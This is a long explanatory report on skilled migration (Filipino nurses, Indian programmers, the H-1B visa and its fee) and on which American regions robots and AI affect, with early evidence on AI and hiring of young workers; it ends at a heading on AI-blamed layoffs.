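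Not all of the nursing graduates found work that used their training. Abarcar and Theoharides estimate that the visas raised the number of people working as nurses in the Philippines by 83%, but the health system had not grown much. Some nurses paid hospitals to let them volunteer. Other graduates took jobs in call centres, which paid better than nursing. It is unclear whether they would have done better if they had stayed in their original subjects.

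### Indian programmers

The H-1B, the main US temporary visa for skilled foreign workers, had a similar effect on computing in India. Congress created it in 1990, and by the mid-1990s employers wanted more than the 65,000 visas allowed each year. Congress raised the cap in several steps from 1998 and lowered it again in 2004. These changes had little to do with conditions in India, so researchers could use them to study how Indians responded when their chances of working in America rose or fell.

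Khanna and Morales (2024), in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, studied enrolment at 437 Indian colleges. They used LinkedIn profiles to work out which courses already had many former students in the United States, since those courses should give a new student the best chance of a visa. In simplified form, their model is

$$\ln N_{sf,t+1} = \beta\,(E_{sf} \times \ln C_t) + \text{controls}$$

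*N* is the number of students at college *s* in subject *f*, *E* is the strength of that course's links to the United States and *C* is the H-1B cap. The researchers estimate that β is between 0.12 and 0.17. So if Congress raised the cap by 10%, enrolment would grow by roughly 1.2% to 1.7% more in a course with American links one standard deviation stronger.

People also changed occupations. Batista and colleagues report that when migration raised the earnings of Indians in the United States by 10%, IT employment in India rose by 5.8%. It would have fallen if emigration had only removed programmers. Younger workers responded more than older ones, as expected if people were choosing careers in the hope of getting a visa.

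Many of these people never got a visa. Others went back to India when their visas ran out after three to six years, because Indians face long queues for permanent residence. Indian firms could hire both groups, and in the mid-2000s India overtook the United States as the largest software exporter.

Khanna and Morales used a model of the two economies to estimate how much of this growth was due to the visas. They estimated that Indian IT output was 25% higher in 2010, and American IT output 1% higher, than if only half as many Indians had migrated between 1995 and 2010.

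### When departures do harm

A country is unlikely to gain from skilled emigration if its colleges can't grow. In the Philippines, most of the new nursing courses opened at private colleges that already taught other subjects. Nursing enrolment barely rose in provinces with fewer of these colleges. McKenzie points out that some countries cap the number of medical students even when many doctors leave, which makes a gain much less likely.

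The odds of getting a visa also matter, because if everyone who trained could leave, few of the extra skilled workers would stay. In Fiji, discrimination led many ethnic Indians to study so that they could emigrate. Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *International Migration*, estimate that Fiji gained 1.1 new skilled workers for each one who left, far below the estimate for Filipino nurses.

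Brain gain probably won't help American factory towns, because there is no cap on migration within the country. Young people can move freely from Dayton to Austin, so Dayton could train many more programmers and keep very few of them.

A lasting gain also depends on jobs at home. Engineering enrolment in India dipped when Congress lowered the H-1B cap in 2004, but it did not fall all the way back to its original level, because the Indian IT industry was hiring by then. In the Philippines, where hospitals had not expanded in the same way, nursing enrolment fell almost to its original level after the extra visas ran out in 2007.

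Emigration can harm firms at first even where it does no lasting damage. After several Eastern European countries joined the European Union, many of their graduates went west. Labour costs in the affected countries rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, according to research cited by Batista and colleagues, but these effects faded as firms adjusted. The Italian towns that lost young people after the financial crisis had fewer new firms as a result. This harm may also have been temporary, though the study of those towns does not show whether they recovered.

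The evidence on how emigration affects research in the countries people leave is mixed. When researchers with foreign contacts left the new EU members, scientists in those countries took part in fewer international collaborations. But emigrants can pass on ideas from abroad. Across European countries, each 1% increase in emigration due to changes in the rules on movement led to 0.64% more patent applications at home over the next two years. When an African scientist trained in the United States returned home, colleagues who had never left published 12% more.

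People most often fear a brain drain in medicine. A third of the doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated. Yet a study of 53 African countries found no sign that emigration had substantially reduced the number of doctors and nurses or worsened the population's health. Even doctors who don't emigrate may stay away from rural patients because conditions in those areas are poor.

Most of the best evidence comes from the Philippines, India and a few other middle-income countries. The Philippines and India had private colleges, English-speaking graduates and long-standing ties to the United States. The *Science* review acknowledges that small, poor or unstable countries may fare worse, because people there have fewer chances to study or to invest money from abroad. The review also shares authors with the main studies of the nurses and programmers.

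### What H-1B workers did to American jobs and pay

Immigrants made up 8.9% of American computer scientists in 1994 and more than 20% in 2010, by which time more than half of these immigrants were from India. Khanna reports in *From Asia, With Skills* that the occupation grew from about 1 million workers in 1990 to 4.34 million in 2019, while total American employment grew by about 28%. Many immigrants therefore filled new jobs instead of taking over existing ones.

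Firms that hire H-1B workers tend to expand without significantly displacing Americans, according to *Understanding the Potential Impact of H-1B Visa Program Changes* (Morales, 2025). That is reassuring for the firms' own staff, but Americans across an occupation could still lose out if more competition made the occupation less attractive.

Khanna and Morales's model suggests that this happened in computing. It estimates that there were 3.89% fewer US-born computer scientists in 2010 than there would have been if half as many Indians had migrated, because some had moved to other work. Other Americans gained, since firms with more programmers also need managers, and cheaper software makes other industries more productive. American workers as a whole gained about $13,000 for each migrant, but, as with Chinese imports, those who competed most directly with foreign workers lost out.

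The effect on pay is harder to establish. Borjas (2026), in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*, estimates that H-1B workers earn 15.5% less than comparable Americans. EIG's Adam Ozimek and a co-author have published a critique, as has the economist Michael Clemens. Borjas revised his paper in response, but his main result did not change. If he is right, the gap suggests that some employers save money by hiring H-1B workers, but it does not by itself show that these workers lowered Americans' pay.

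### How visa limits move work abroad

A firm that can't get a visa for an Indian engineer may be able to employ the same engineer in India. The economist Britta Glennon found that when H-1B restrictions made it hard for American multinationals to hire through the programme, they increasingly moved operations abroad, particularly to India and Canada. Morales also cites research showing that many skilled workers who fail to get an H-1B move to Canada and strengthen its IT industry.

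Glennon's finding is compatible with the Indian evidence that generous visas helped to move software production to India, because the two effects work at different speeds. The chance of a visa encourages Indians to study computing, which over several years gives India more programmers. A sudden cut in visas then leaves American firms with jobs to fill and suitable people in India to fill them. The United States increased and then cut the number of visas within about six years, so it encouraged offshoring in both ways.

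Vance treats immigration and offshoring as two forms of the same reliance on cheap labour. But if firms can replace one with the other, limiting skilled immigration will send some of the work abroad unless the government also restricts offshoring.

Tighter limits on skilled immigration would probably cost Americans a modest amount overall. Morales estimates that a permanent 10% cut in the number of college-educated immigrants would make US natives worse off by about $2.9 billion a year, or roughly $10 each.

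### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025, Donald Trump announced a one-time fee of $100,000 for new H-1B visas. Twenty states sued, and in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in their favour (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July a federal appeals court in Boston refused to put the ruling on hold (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

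Trump renewed the fee anyway on 18 September 2026, extending it until 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). A separate order calls for closer scrutiny of employers accused of laying off Americans while using the H-1B programme. According to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026), the renewed fee was still blocked in court, so the government could not charge it in late September 2026.

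Borjas doubts that even a larger fee would reduce demand for H-1B workers much. If an employer keeps a worker for six years, a $100,000 fee costs about $16,700 a year. With H-1B workers paid 15.5% less than comparable Americans, the employer breaks even if the American would earn about $107,500. If the worker stays only three years, the break-even salary rises to about $215,000. On these figures, the fee would discourage firms that pay modest salaries or expect staff to leave soon, but might not deter a firm hiring a senior engineer.

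Large IT outsourcing firms seem to be seeking fewer H-1B visas. PTI's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) mentions a reported 92% fall in their registrations. The fee is an obvious possible reason, though other changes in visa policy or a weaker need for new programmers could also have contributed. The number of H-1B workers coming to the United States may not fall, because in most years employers have wanted more visas than the cap allows, and other firms may use the ones the outsourcing companies no longer seek.

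### Did skilled migration weaken the factory regions?

Skilled-migration policy seems to have had little effect on the factory regions. H-1B workers need an employer to sponsor them, and most sponsors were not furniture or toy makers. In 1999 about two thirds of the visas went to people in computer-related jobs. NBER's *The Rise of High-Skilled Migration from Asia to the US* reports that workers from India, China, South Korea, Japan and the Philippines made up 3.6% of employed graduates in the US in 1990 and 7.3% in 2019. They were concentrated in information technology, higher education, innovation and health care.

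Much of that work is in technology hubs and university towns such as San Jose and Boston, so most H-1B workers probably settled there. The places most exposed to Chinese imports had fewer immigrants of all kinds than other places.

The programme is also small compared with the job losses from trade. The current limit is 65,000 visas a year plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). These visas are spread across the country, whereas Chinese imports may have eliminated a million or more factory jobs, many of them in a few regions. Industries where Chinese imports grew more also lost more factory jobs, which would be hard to explain if skilled immigrants had caused the losses.

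Skilled immigration could still have affected factory regions indirectly, by helping cities that already had many graduates to grow. Those cities attracted graduates from elsewhere in the United States, while places like Dayton fell behind. But immigrants also filled jobs that might otherwise have drawn more graduates out of Dayton. None of the studies discussed here measures which effect was larger.

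Fewer H-1B visas would probably not have brought software jobs to Hickory either. The multinationals Glennon studied turned to India and Canada, which already had many programmers, and a factory town with few graduates could not have supplied them. For these towns, the policy's main failing may be that it did little to bring skilled people in. Medicine is a partial exception. *Migration Policy and the Supply of Foreign Physicians* examines a visa waiver meant to bring foreign doctors to areas with a shortage.

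### Indian and Philippine cities that grew on offshored services

Some of the places that gained most from offshoring could now be among the most exposed to AI. Cities such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad in India grew by writing software for foreign customers, and Manila and Cebu in the Philippines grew by answering their phone calls and handling their paperwork. Software rose from 2% of India's exports in 1995 to 26% by the turn of the century.

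Like Hickory, these cities depend on a narrow range of work for distant buyers. A bank in New York that replaces its call centre with AI may end a contract in Manila without laying off anyone in the United States. The loss would not appear in American job figures, and the Federal Reserve and Congress would have little reason to respond.

Offshored work may be easier to automate than other office work. A firm can usually send a task abroad only if it can be described clearly and done by computer or phone, which also makes it suitable for AI. Digital Planet projects some of the heaviest American job losses for computer programmers, and much of the work in Bengaluru is similar to theirs.

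Indian and Filipino workers cost less than Americans, so a firm saves less by replacing them with AI. If AI makes software much cheaper, customers may also order enough of it to keep many programmers in work.

The fall in visa registrations in 2026 is poor evidence of AI's effect on hiring in these cities, because registrations measure how many people outsourcing firms tried to send to America, not how many they employed in India. If American firms respond to visa limits as Glennon found, the limits should increase hiring in India, while AI may reduce it. AI could therefore be having a large effect there even if employment is stable, and job losses would be stronger evidence of such an effect than they would be without the visa limits.

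The research on brain gain can't be used to measure that effect, because it mostly covers years before generative AI. But the experience of Filipino nurses suggests how a fall in demand could affect students. The extra American visas ran out in February 2007, yet the number of nursing graduates kept rising until 2009, because students who had enrolled before the visas ran out were still finishing their degrees. Indian engineering degrees also take four years, so students who chose computing in 2023 will look for their first jobs in 2027.

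## Which regions robots and AI reach

Automation could do the most harm in places that Chinese imports had already weakened, but industrial robots have so far eliminated jobs mostly in other places, especially the car-making towns of the Midwest. AI software threatens office work, which exists in every region but mostly in large cities. Weak factory regions could still suffer, because some faced both import competition and robots, and because job losses in a city can hurt the towns around it.

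### Measuring exposure to robots

An industrial robot is an automatic machine that its owner can reprogram for several tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. A loom or a crane doesn't count, because it has only one purpose. Between 1993 and 2007 American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers. The car industry used 38% of all robots and the electronics industry 15%.

Nobody had counted the robots in each town. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, therefore estimated each commuting zone's exposure from its mix of industries, much as other economists had done for Chinese imports. For zone *c*:

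$$R_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci}\left(\frac{\Delta M_i}{L_i} - g_i\,\frac{M_i}{L_i}\right)$$

Here *ℓ* is industry *i*'s share of local jobs, Δ*M* is the number of robots the industry added, *M* is the number it started with, *L* is its workforce in thousands and *g* is the growth of its output. The last term subtracts the robots the industry would have bought just to produce more in the same way. If car plants provide 20% of a town's jobs and add 30 robots per thousand workers after that subtraction, they add six robots per thousand workers to the town's exposure.

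Firms may also buy robots for reasons that affect jobs directly, such as a union's demand for higher pay. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, where firms were ahead of American ones in adopting them. They combined these figures with each American zone's mix of industries in 1970, long before most of the robots arrived.

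"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers in a commuting zone lowered the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no robots. That is about six lost jobs per robot. Some were factory jobs, and others were in shops, building firms and personal services that had lost customers.

For the whole country, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated smaller losses of 0.2 percentage points in employment, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42% in wages. The national losses are smaller partly because robots make goods cheaper for buyers everywhere, and the robots' owners may live far from the factory. These national estimates depend on a model of how commuting zones trade with each other.

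About three quarters of the additional people without work had stopped looking for it. More people also claimed retirement and disability benefits, as in the places exposed to Chinese imports. Non-wage income did not noticeably rise in the towns that got the robots, so the profits probably went elsewhere.

The local results are fairly convincing. Between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived, employment and wages followed similar paths in more and less exposed zones. When Acemoglu and Restrepo left out the ten most exposed zones, which included Detroit, the estimated job loss was larger but less precise. Graetz and Michaels, who compared industries in several countries, were more positive about wages, finding that robots raised productivity and pay but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers.

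### Robots and imports hit different towns

Exposure to robots varied widely across the United States. Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile, had about one more robot per thousand workers than Omaha, at the 25th. Detroit had about nine more than West Palm Beach. If the effect on employment is proportional to exposure, that gap would have lowered Detroit's employment rate by about four percentage points relative to West Palm Beach's.

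Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Robots and Job Evidence*, report how closely exposure to robots matched other changes in the same zones. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 means no relation:

| Other change or characteristic | Correlation with exposure to robots |
|---|---|
| Chinese imports | 0.05 |
| Offshoring | 0.05 |
| Share of routine jobs | 0.28 |
| Mexican imports | 0.43 |

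Robots and Chinese imports affected largely different industries. Robots spread fastest among makers of cars, plastics, chemicals and metal products. Textile and furniture factories bought few robots, so Hickory, which lost work to China, probably lost little to robots. Chinese imports tended to grow less in manufacturing industries that adopted more robots.

The overlap with Mexican imports is much larger, which matters for the offshoring debate because American firms themselves moved a lot of work to Mexico. A Midwestern town that made car parts could lose some jobs to a plant in Mexico and others to robots at home. The broader measure of offshoring shows no such overlap, so this pattern may be specific to Mexico.

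Some places still had both robots and Chinese imports. If the two were unrelated, about 45 of the 722 zones, or one in 16, would by chance be in the most exposed quarter for both.

### Why fewer people moved to the robot towns

Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, compared the two shocks in the same zones from 1990 to 2015. They too found almost no correlation between them, with robots concentrated in the Midwest and Chinese imports in the Southeast and Northeast. Both reduced factory employment, but only robots noticeably reduced population growth:

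| Effect of one standard deviation of exposure, per decade | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −1.4% | −5.4% |
| Other jobs | A fall of similar size | No fall, perhaps a rise |
| Growth of working-age population | −0.56 points | No significant change |

The population result may seem surprising because Chinese imports eliminated more factory jobs than robots did. Faber and colleagues explain it by what happened outside manufacturing. Robots also reduced employment in shops, construction, business services and professional services, and some of those jobs would have gone to graduates from other places. On average, Chinese imports did not reduce employment in these sectors, and they increased hiring outside manufacturing in zones that already had many service jobs.

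Robots slowed population growth because fewer people moved in, almost four fewer for each robot, and not because more people left. Most of the response came from people with at least some college, whose number fell by 0.60% for each 1% fall in employment, compared with 0.27% for people with less education. Robots slowed population growth only in zones whose neighbouring zones had many educated people who might otherwise have moved in.

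This is a form of brain drain for a Midwestern car town, because young engineers who would have taken jobs there go elsewhere, even if no residents leave. It fits what Quintana González found in Dayton and similar cities, where a lack of arrivals mattered more than departures.

The reason robots harmed other local employers is less certain. In Faber and colleagues' model, differences in cost savings could explain the whole gap between the effects of robots and Chinese imports. A firm that saves a lot by buying parts from China can cut its prices, sell more and hire designers and sales staff. If a robot saves the firm less, it has less reason to expand, but the workers it replaces still spend less in local shops.

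The contrast in population is also less certain than the contrast in jobs. Greenland and colleagues found that Chinese imports did slow population growth. Faber and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and theirs to their stricter adjustments for other trends. Acemoglu and Restrepo got inconsistent estimates of how robots affected migration. Faber and colleagues used fuller population counts, which should make their estimate more reliable, but estimates of the effect's size vary with the method.

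### AI-driven machines before chatbots

Factories were using AI well before ChatGPT, including machine vision cameras to inspect parts and automated guided vehicles to carry materials. In *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yueling Huang (2025) studied both, along with machine learning, voice recognition and language-processing software. Huang estimated each American zone's exposure from the share of firms in each industry that used these technologies, and used adoption in Europe to exclude causes particular to the United States.

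Between 2010 and 2021, the share of people with jobs fell by almost one percentage point more in a zone with exposure one standard deviation higher, and the average wage fell by 2.3% more. These figures account for robots and import competition, and the results were similar when the comparison ended in 2019, before the pandemic. The losses were largest in manufacturing and low-skilled services, and among middle-skilled workers.

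Early uses of AI seem to have harmed much the same kinds of workers as robots did, even though most task scores rate highly educated people as more exposed. But the study combines all five technologies in one average, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from factory machines. It also covers almost no generative AI, which does far more office work.

As with robots, the national effect could be quite different from the regional one. In Yueling Huang's model, each additional firm in a thousand that adopts AI changes national employment by somewhere between a fall of 0.20 percentage points and a rise of 0.15, depending on how much money AI saves. If the savings are small, AI mostly displaces workers, but large savings raise incomes enough to create other jobs.

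Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) found a more hopeful pattern in their study of the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Places that adopted more AI gained jobs and attracted educated workers. But the study measured adoption by how tight the local market for AI workers was, which may identify places that build AI, and towns whose firms only buy it could fare worse.

AEI says the geography of AI could be read as good news for regions that earlier automation and trade had already harmed, because machines have done much of what they can to "muscle" work and AI now affects "brain" work on the coasts. AEI adds that this may hold only until robotics catches up. If general-purpose robots can soon do jobs that were too varied for a welding arm, furniture towns like Hickory would lose the protection they had from making things that robots handled badly.

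### How a task score becomes a map

Researchers cannot follow AI software to particular places as easily as they can count robots by industry. They usually start with the tasks in each occupation. In the version of Eloundou and colleagues' scores that Manning and Aguirre use, an occupation's exposure is

$$e_o = c_o + \tfrac{1}{2}s_o$$

where *c* is the share of tasks that a chatbot alone could do in half the time, and *s* is the share for which it would need extra software. Suppose a secretary has 20 tasks, of which eight are in the first group and eight in the second. The exposure score is then 60%.

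To get a score for a region, researchers can average the scores of all its workers:

$$A_r = \sum_o \ell_{ro}\,e_o$$

Here *ℓ* is the share of region *r*'s jobs in each occupation. The table applies this to an invented office city and an invented factory town:

| Kind of work | Exposure score | Share of jobs in the office city | Share of jobs in the factory town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and professional | 50% | 50% | 30% |
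| Shops, care and other services | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Factory work, building and driving | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Average exposure | | 36% | 28% |

The two places have very different economies, but their scores differ by only eight points because the factory town also has managers, accountants and school secretaries. Brookings found a similarly small gap in real data, with exposure of 35% in urban areas and 30% in rural ones. This overlap in jobs is partly why EIG finds exposure to AI so evenly spread.

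Counting only workers whose scores are above a cut-off can make the map look more uneven. If the cut-off is 50%, half the workers in the same office city count as exposed, but only 30% of those in the factory town do. Neither method allows for local differences within an occupation. An office clerk in a small town gets the same score as one in Manhattan, even if the small-town clerk spends much of the day dealing with visitors.

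Using different occupation scores can also change the map. Brookings made an older map, based on 2017 data, by comparing the text of AI patents with job descriptions. It showed high exposure in large, dense cities and in many cities in the American interior. Patents cover factory uses of AI as well as office software, which may explain why the inland cities ranked high.

*The political geography of AI exposure*, which Mark Muro and two colleagues published with Brookings in June 2026, maps AI exposure by county. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, although most American counties voted Republican. The main reason is that professionals, whose jobs are more exposed, cluster in cities, which tend to vote Democratic. The other 38 counties did not vote Democratic, so AI is also a concern outside Democratic strongholds.

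The Brookings analysis also separates work that AI takes over from work that it only helps with. In Manhattan, 14% to 19% of workers have occupations in which AI already automates tasks, according to Fortune (2026). This figure is better evidence of present use than a score for what AI could do, but these workers have not necessarily lost their jobs.

### Places that rank badly on both exposure and adaptability

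A map of exposure puts San Jose near the top, but many people there have savings and other employers to try. To find workers in a weaker position, Manning and Aguirre combined exposure with their index of capacity to adapt. For each occupation, they calculated

$$C_o = \text{rank}\left(\frac{z_W + z_T + z_D - z_A}{4}\right)$$

Each *z* is how many standard deviations the occupation is from the average worker's. *W* is the typical worker's savings minus unsecured debts, not counting homes, cars or businesses. *T* is how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones. *D* is the density of jobs in the areas where people in the occupation work, and *A* is the share of the occupation's workers aged 55 or over. The result is a rank from 0 to 100%. Secretaries rank at 14%, which means they are better placed than only about a seventh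 of American workers.

The more exposed occupations rank well mainly because their workers have more savings. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings, 0.43 with job density and only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings let people look for work for longer, but in most of the studies that Manning and Aguirre review, extra money did little to raise pay in the next job. The index is therefore better evidence that exposed professionals can get through a few months without work than that they will recover their old salaries.

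College towns and state capitals have the largest shares of workers who are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. Besides Laramie and Frankfort, these places include Huntsville in Texas, Stillwater in Oklahoma, Springfield in Illinois and Carson City in Nevada. Even at the highest share, 6.9%, a town with 10,000 jobs would have only about 300 more such workers than it would at the average share.

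The map probably understates how badly placed workers in small towns are. It shows which occupations are common in each town, but it scores job density as a national average for each occupation, so a secretary in Laramie counts as having the same access to other jobs as a secretary in Chicago. In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that two clerks may have very different job options nearby.

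### Former factory towns that depend on clerical work

Some towns that lost their factories may have replaced them with call centres, insurance offices or government offices. Such a town could lose its main kind of work twice, first to imports and then to AI. These towns are hard to identify from the available maps, partly because of which workers Manning and Aguirre count.

Their group of 6.1 million highly exposed workers with little capacity to adapt consists of just ten occupations:

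| Occupation | Workers | AI exposure | Capacity to adapt (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.7 million | 59% | 14% |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23% |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 53% | 24% |
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 170,000 | 58% | 11% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 157,000 | 50% | 15% |
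| Interviewers for government benefits | 156,000 | 59% | 18% |
| Three smaller occupations | 118,000 | 50–62% | 3–18% |

Receptionists and insurance claims clerks fall just outside the group because they rank at 30% for capacity to adapt and the cut-off is 25%. Customer service representatives, who include many call-centre workers, are also outside it. A former mill town with a large call centre or claims office would therefore not stand out on the map, even though one company could close that office as suddenly as another closed the mill.

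Some of the zones most exposed to robots also have many public offices. Lansing, Michigan, was among the ten most exposed, and it is the state capital, with a large university next door. Mount Pleasant, another of the ten, also has a university. State and university jobs may have helped to steady these local economies after robots reduced factory work, but many of the clerical jobs there are ones that AI can do, so state and university clerks are now at risk too.

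Many other former factory towns replaced some of their lost jobs with work in hospitals, clinics and schools. Much of this work is treating patients or teaching children, which current AI can't fully take over. But medical secretaries, who book appointments and handle records, are among the workers in the country most exposed to AI, so a clinic could need fewer of them even if it keeps all its nurses.

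Women would suffer most of these losses, since they make up about 86% of the 6.1 million workers. They also took most of the new jobs in the zones exposed to Chinese imports, so AI could remove some of the office jobs that women there found after the factories closed.

### How losses in cities could reach weaker regions

A factory town with little office work could still suffer if AI put many people in cities out of work, partly because those people would spend less. Manning and Aguirre cite a Danish study in which households that lost a job cut their spending by about 30% of the lost income. If Americans did the same, the $757 billion of lost income in Digital Planet's median case would reduce spending by roughly $230 billion a year.

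Restaurants and builders near the displaced workers would lose business first. But people short of money also put off buying cars and furniture, so some of the loss would reach Detroit and Hickory. Holiday towns and places within commuting distance of a large city could be hurt even more.

AI could also help such places by making services cheaper. A furniture maker in Hickory might pay less for software and bookkeeping, and it would have few programmers or accountants of its own to lay off. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that, for robots, gains of this kind reduced the national job loss per robot to a little over half the local loss. Whether cheaper services outweighed lost customers would probably depend on how quickly people in the cities found new work.

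AI could also affect a region through state taxes, though none of the studies discussed here measures this. State governments collect much of their income tax from well-paid people in cities and spend some of it on schools in poorer towns. Suppose a city provides 80% of a state's tax revenue, and AI reduces the city's tax payments by 10%. The state then loses 8% of its revenue. If it cuts all its spending by the same proportion, a town whose schools get 40% of their money from the state loses 3.2% of its school budget, even if nobody there has lost a job to AI.

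In Texas, state money protected school budgets in the counties exposed to Chinese imports. That worked because the losses were concentrated in some counties and others could still pay. If AI reduced tax revenue in Austin, Dallas and Houston at the same time, the state would have less to share. It could make up the difference by taxing AI profits, but only if it could tax the firms that earned them.

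People who lose office jobs may also compete for work that AI cannot do. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerks who move into child care, which has low exposure to AI, but where jobs could become harder to find if many clerks made that move. Former factory workers and their children would then face more competition for local service jobs, and perhaps lower pay. This would be worst where those jobs had been the main replacement for factory work.

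Some weak regions might keep more of their graduates if employers in San Jose and Boston hired fewer beginners. Faber and colleagues' results suggest that when a place loses jobs, educated people respond strongly, mostly by not moving there. A computing graduate from Dayton might therefore stay at home. But Dayton's employers wanted few graduates even before AI, so that graduate might compete with former factory workers for a job in a shop.

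## How fast AI is displacing work so far

Four years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, total employment in the United States shows no obvious damage from AI. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), but a single weak month can have many causes. The clearest change is that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the jobs most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

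### Beginners in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using the scores of Eloundou and her co-authors.

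Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had kept pace in the exposed jobs, it would have grown by 10% there too, so the shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

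Firms mostly made this change by hiring fewer beginners. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose a job, in both more and less exposed occupations. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, judging by records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. It was flat or rising where people mostly use AI as an assistant. Base pay hardly changed.

The 19% shortfall compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs, so it is not the share of young people who lost work. About 57% of these young workers were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Out of 100 such workers, 57 would be in exposed jobs and 43 in others. If five switched from exposed jobs to other jobs, exposed employment would fall by 9% and other employment would grow by 12%. The shortfall would be 18%, although everyone still had a job. In the real data, total employment of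 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

That was still a poor result, because employment grew in every older age group. In the less exposed occupations, employment grew at similar rates for young and older workers, so there is little sign that beginners who couldn't get office work crowded into other jobs.

### Other reasons to hire fewer young people

Exposed occupations employ more graduates than others, more of their work can be done from home, and they boomed during the pandemic. Any of these differences could produce a link between AI exposure and weak hiring.

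Adjusting for education reduces the estimate most. Without adjustments, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for each occupation's share of graduates, the gap halved to 9 points and was only weakly significant. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, made young graduates less attractive to employers. But AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

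The pandemic also explains some of the fall. By mid-2020 the most exposed jobs had gained 13 points on the least exposed, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, but the other 17 came after ChatGPT appeared, when a return to normal should already have been complete.

Iscenko and Millet (2026), in a paper published by EIG, call the AI explanation flawed. One rival explanation is the rise in American interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changed the Stanford result, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. But the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office jobs.

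In 2022, American firms also lost an immediate tax deduction for research costs, including software development. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the results barely change when the researchers leave out computer occupations. Remote work is harder to rule out. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring in data from online profiles and job advertisements, but for little of it in the ADP data.

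ADP's sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations, so the most serious doubt is whether its clients represent the country. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, the gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. But the pattern isn't limited to ADP's data. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

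### Canada and France

Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or caused more people to leave or lose their jobs. Its researchers used labour force surveys to compare the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives these hiring rates:

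| Group | Before November 2022 | Before August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 29, jobs with low AI exposure | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Ages 15 to 29, jobs AI might take over | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Youth hiring fell more in the jobs that AI affects least, the reverse of the American pattern. The fall in hiring for coding jobs looks like an effect of AI, but firms may have been correcting for hiring too many people around 2020 and 2021, when the hiring rate in coding was above 5%. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, also mentions American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration.

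The Canadian age group is much wider than the American one, which may hide trouble among young graduates in exposed jobs. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) finds that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers work as programmers or accountants, so their troubles mostly reduce hiring in low-exposure jobs, which could make exposed jobs look better by comparison. The Bank of Canada did find a growing risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations, because people there were finding jobs more slowly, not because more of them were losing jobs. But it measured the increase from 2019, well before ChatGPT.

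*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. It adds that some recent trends could be linked to AI.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

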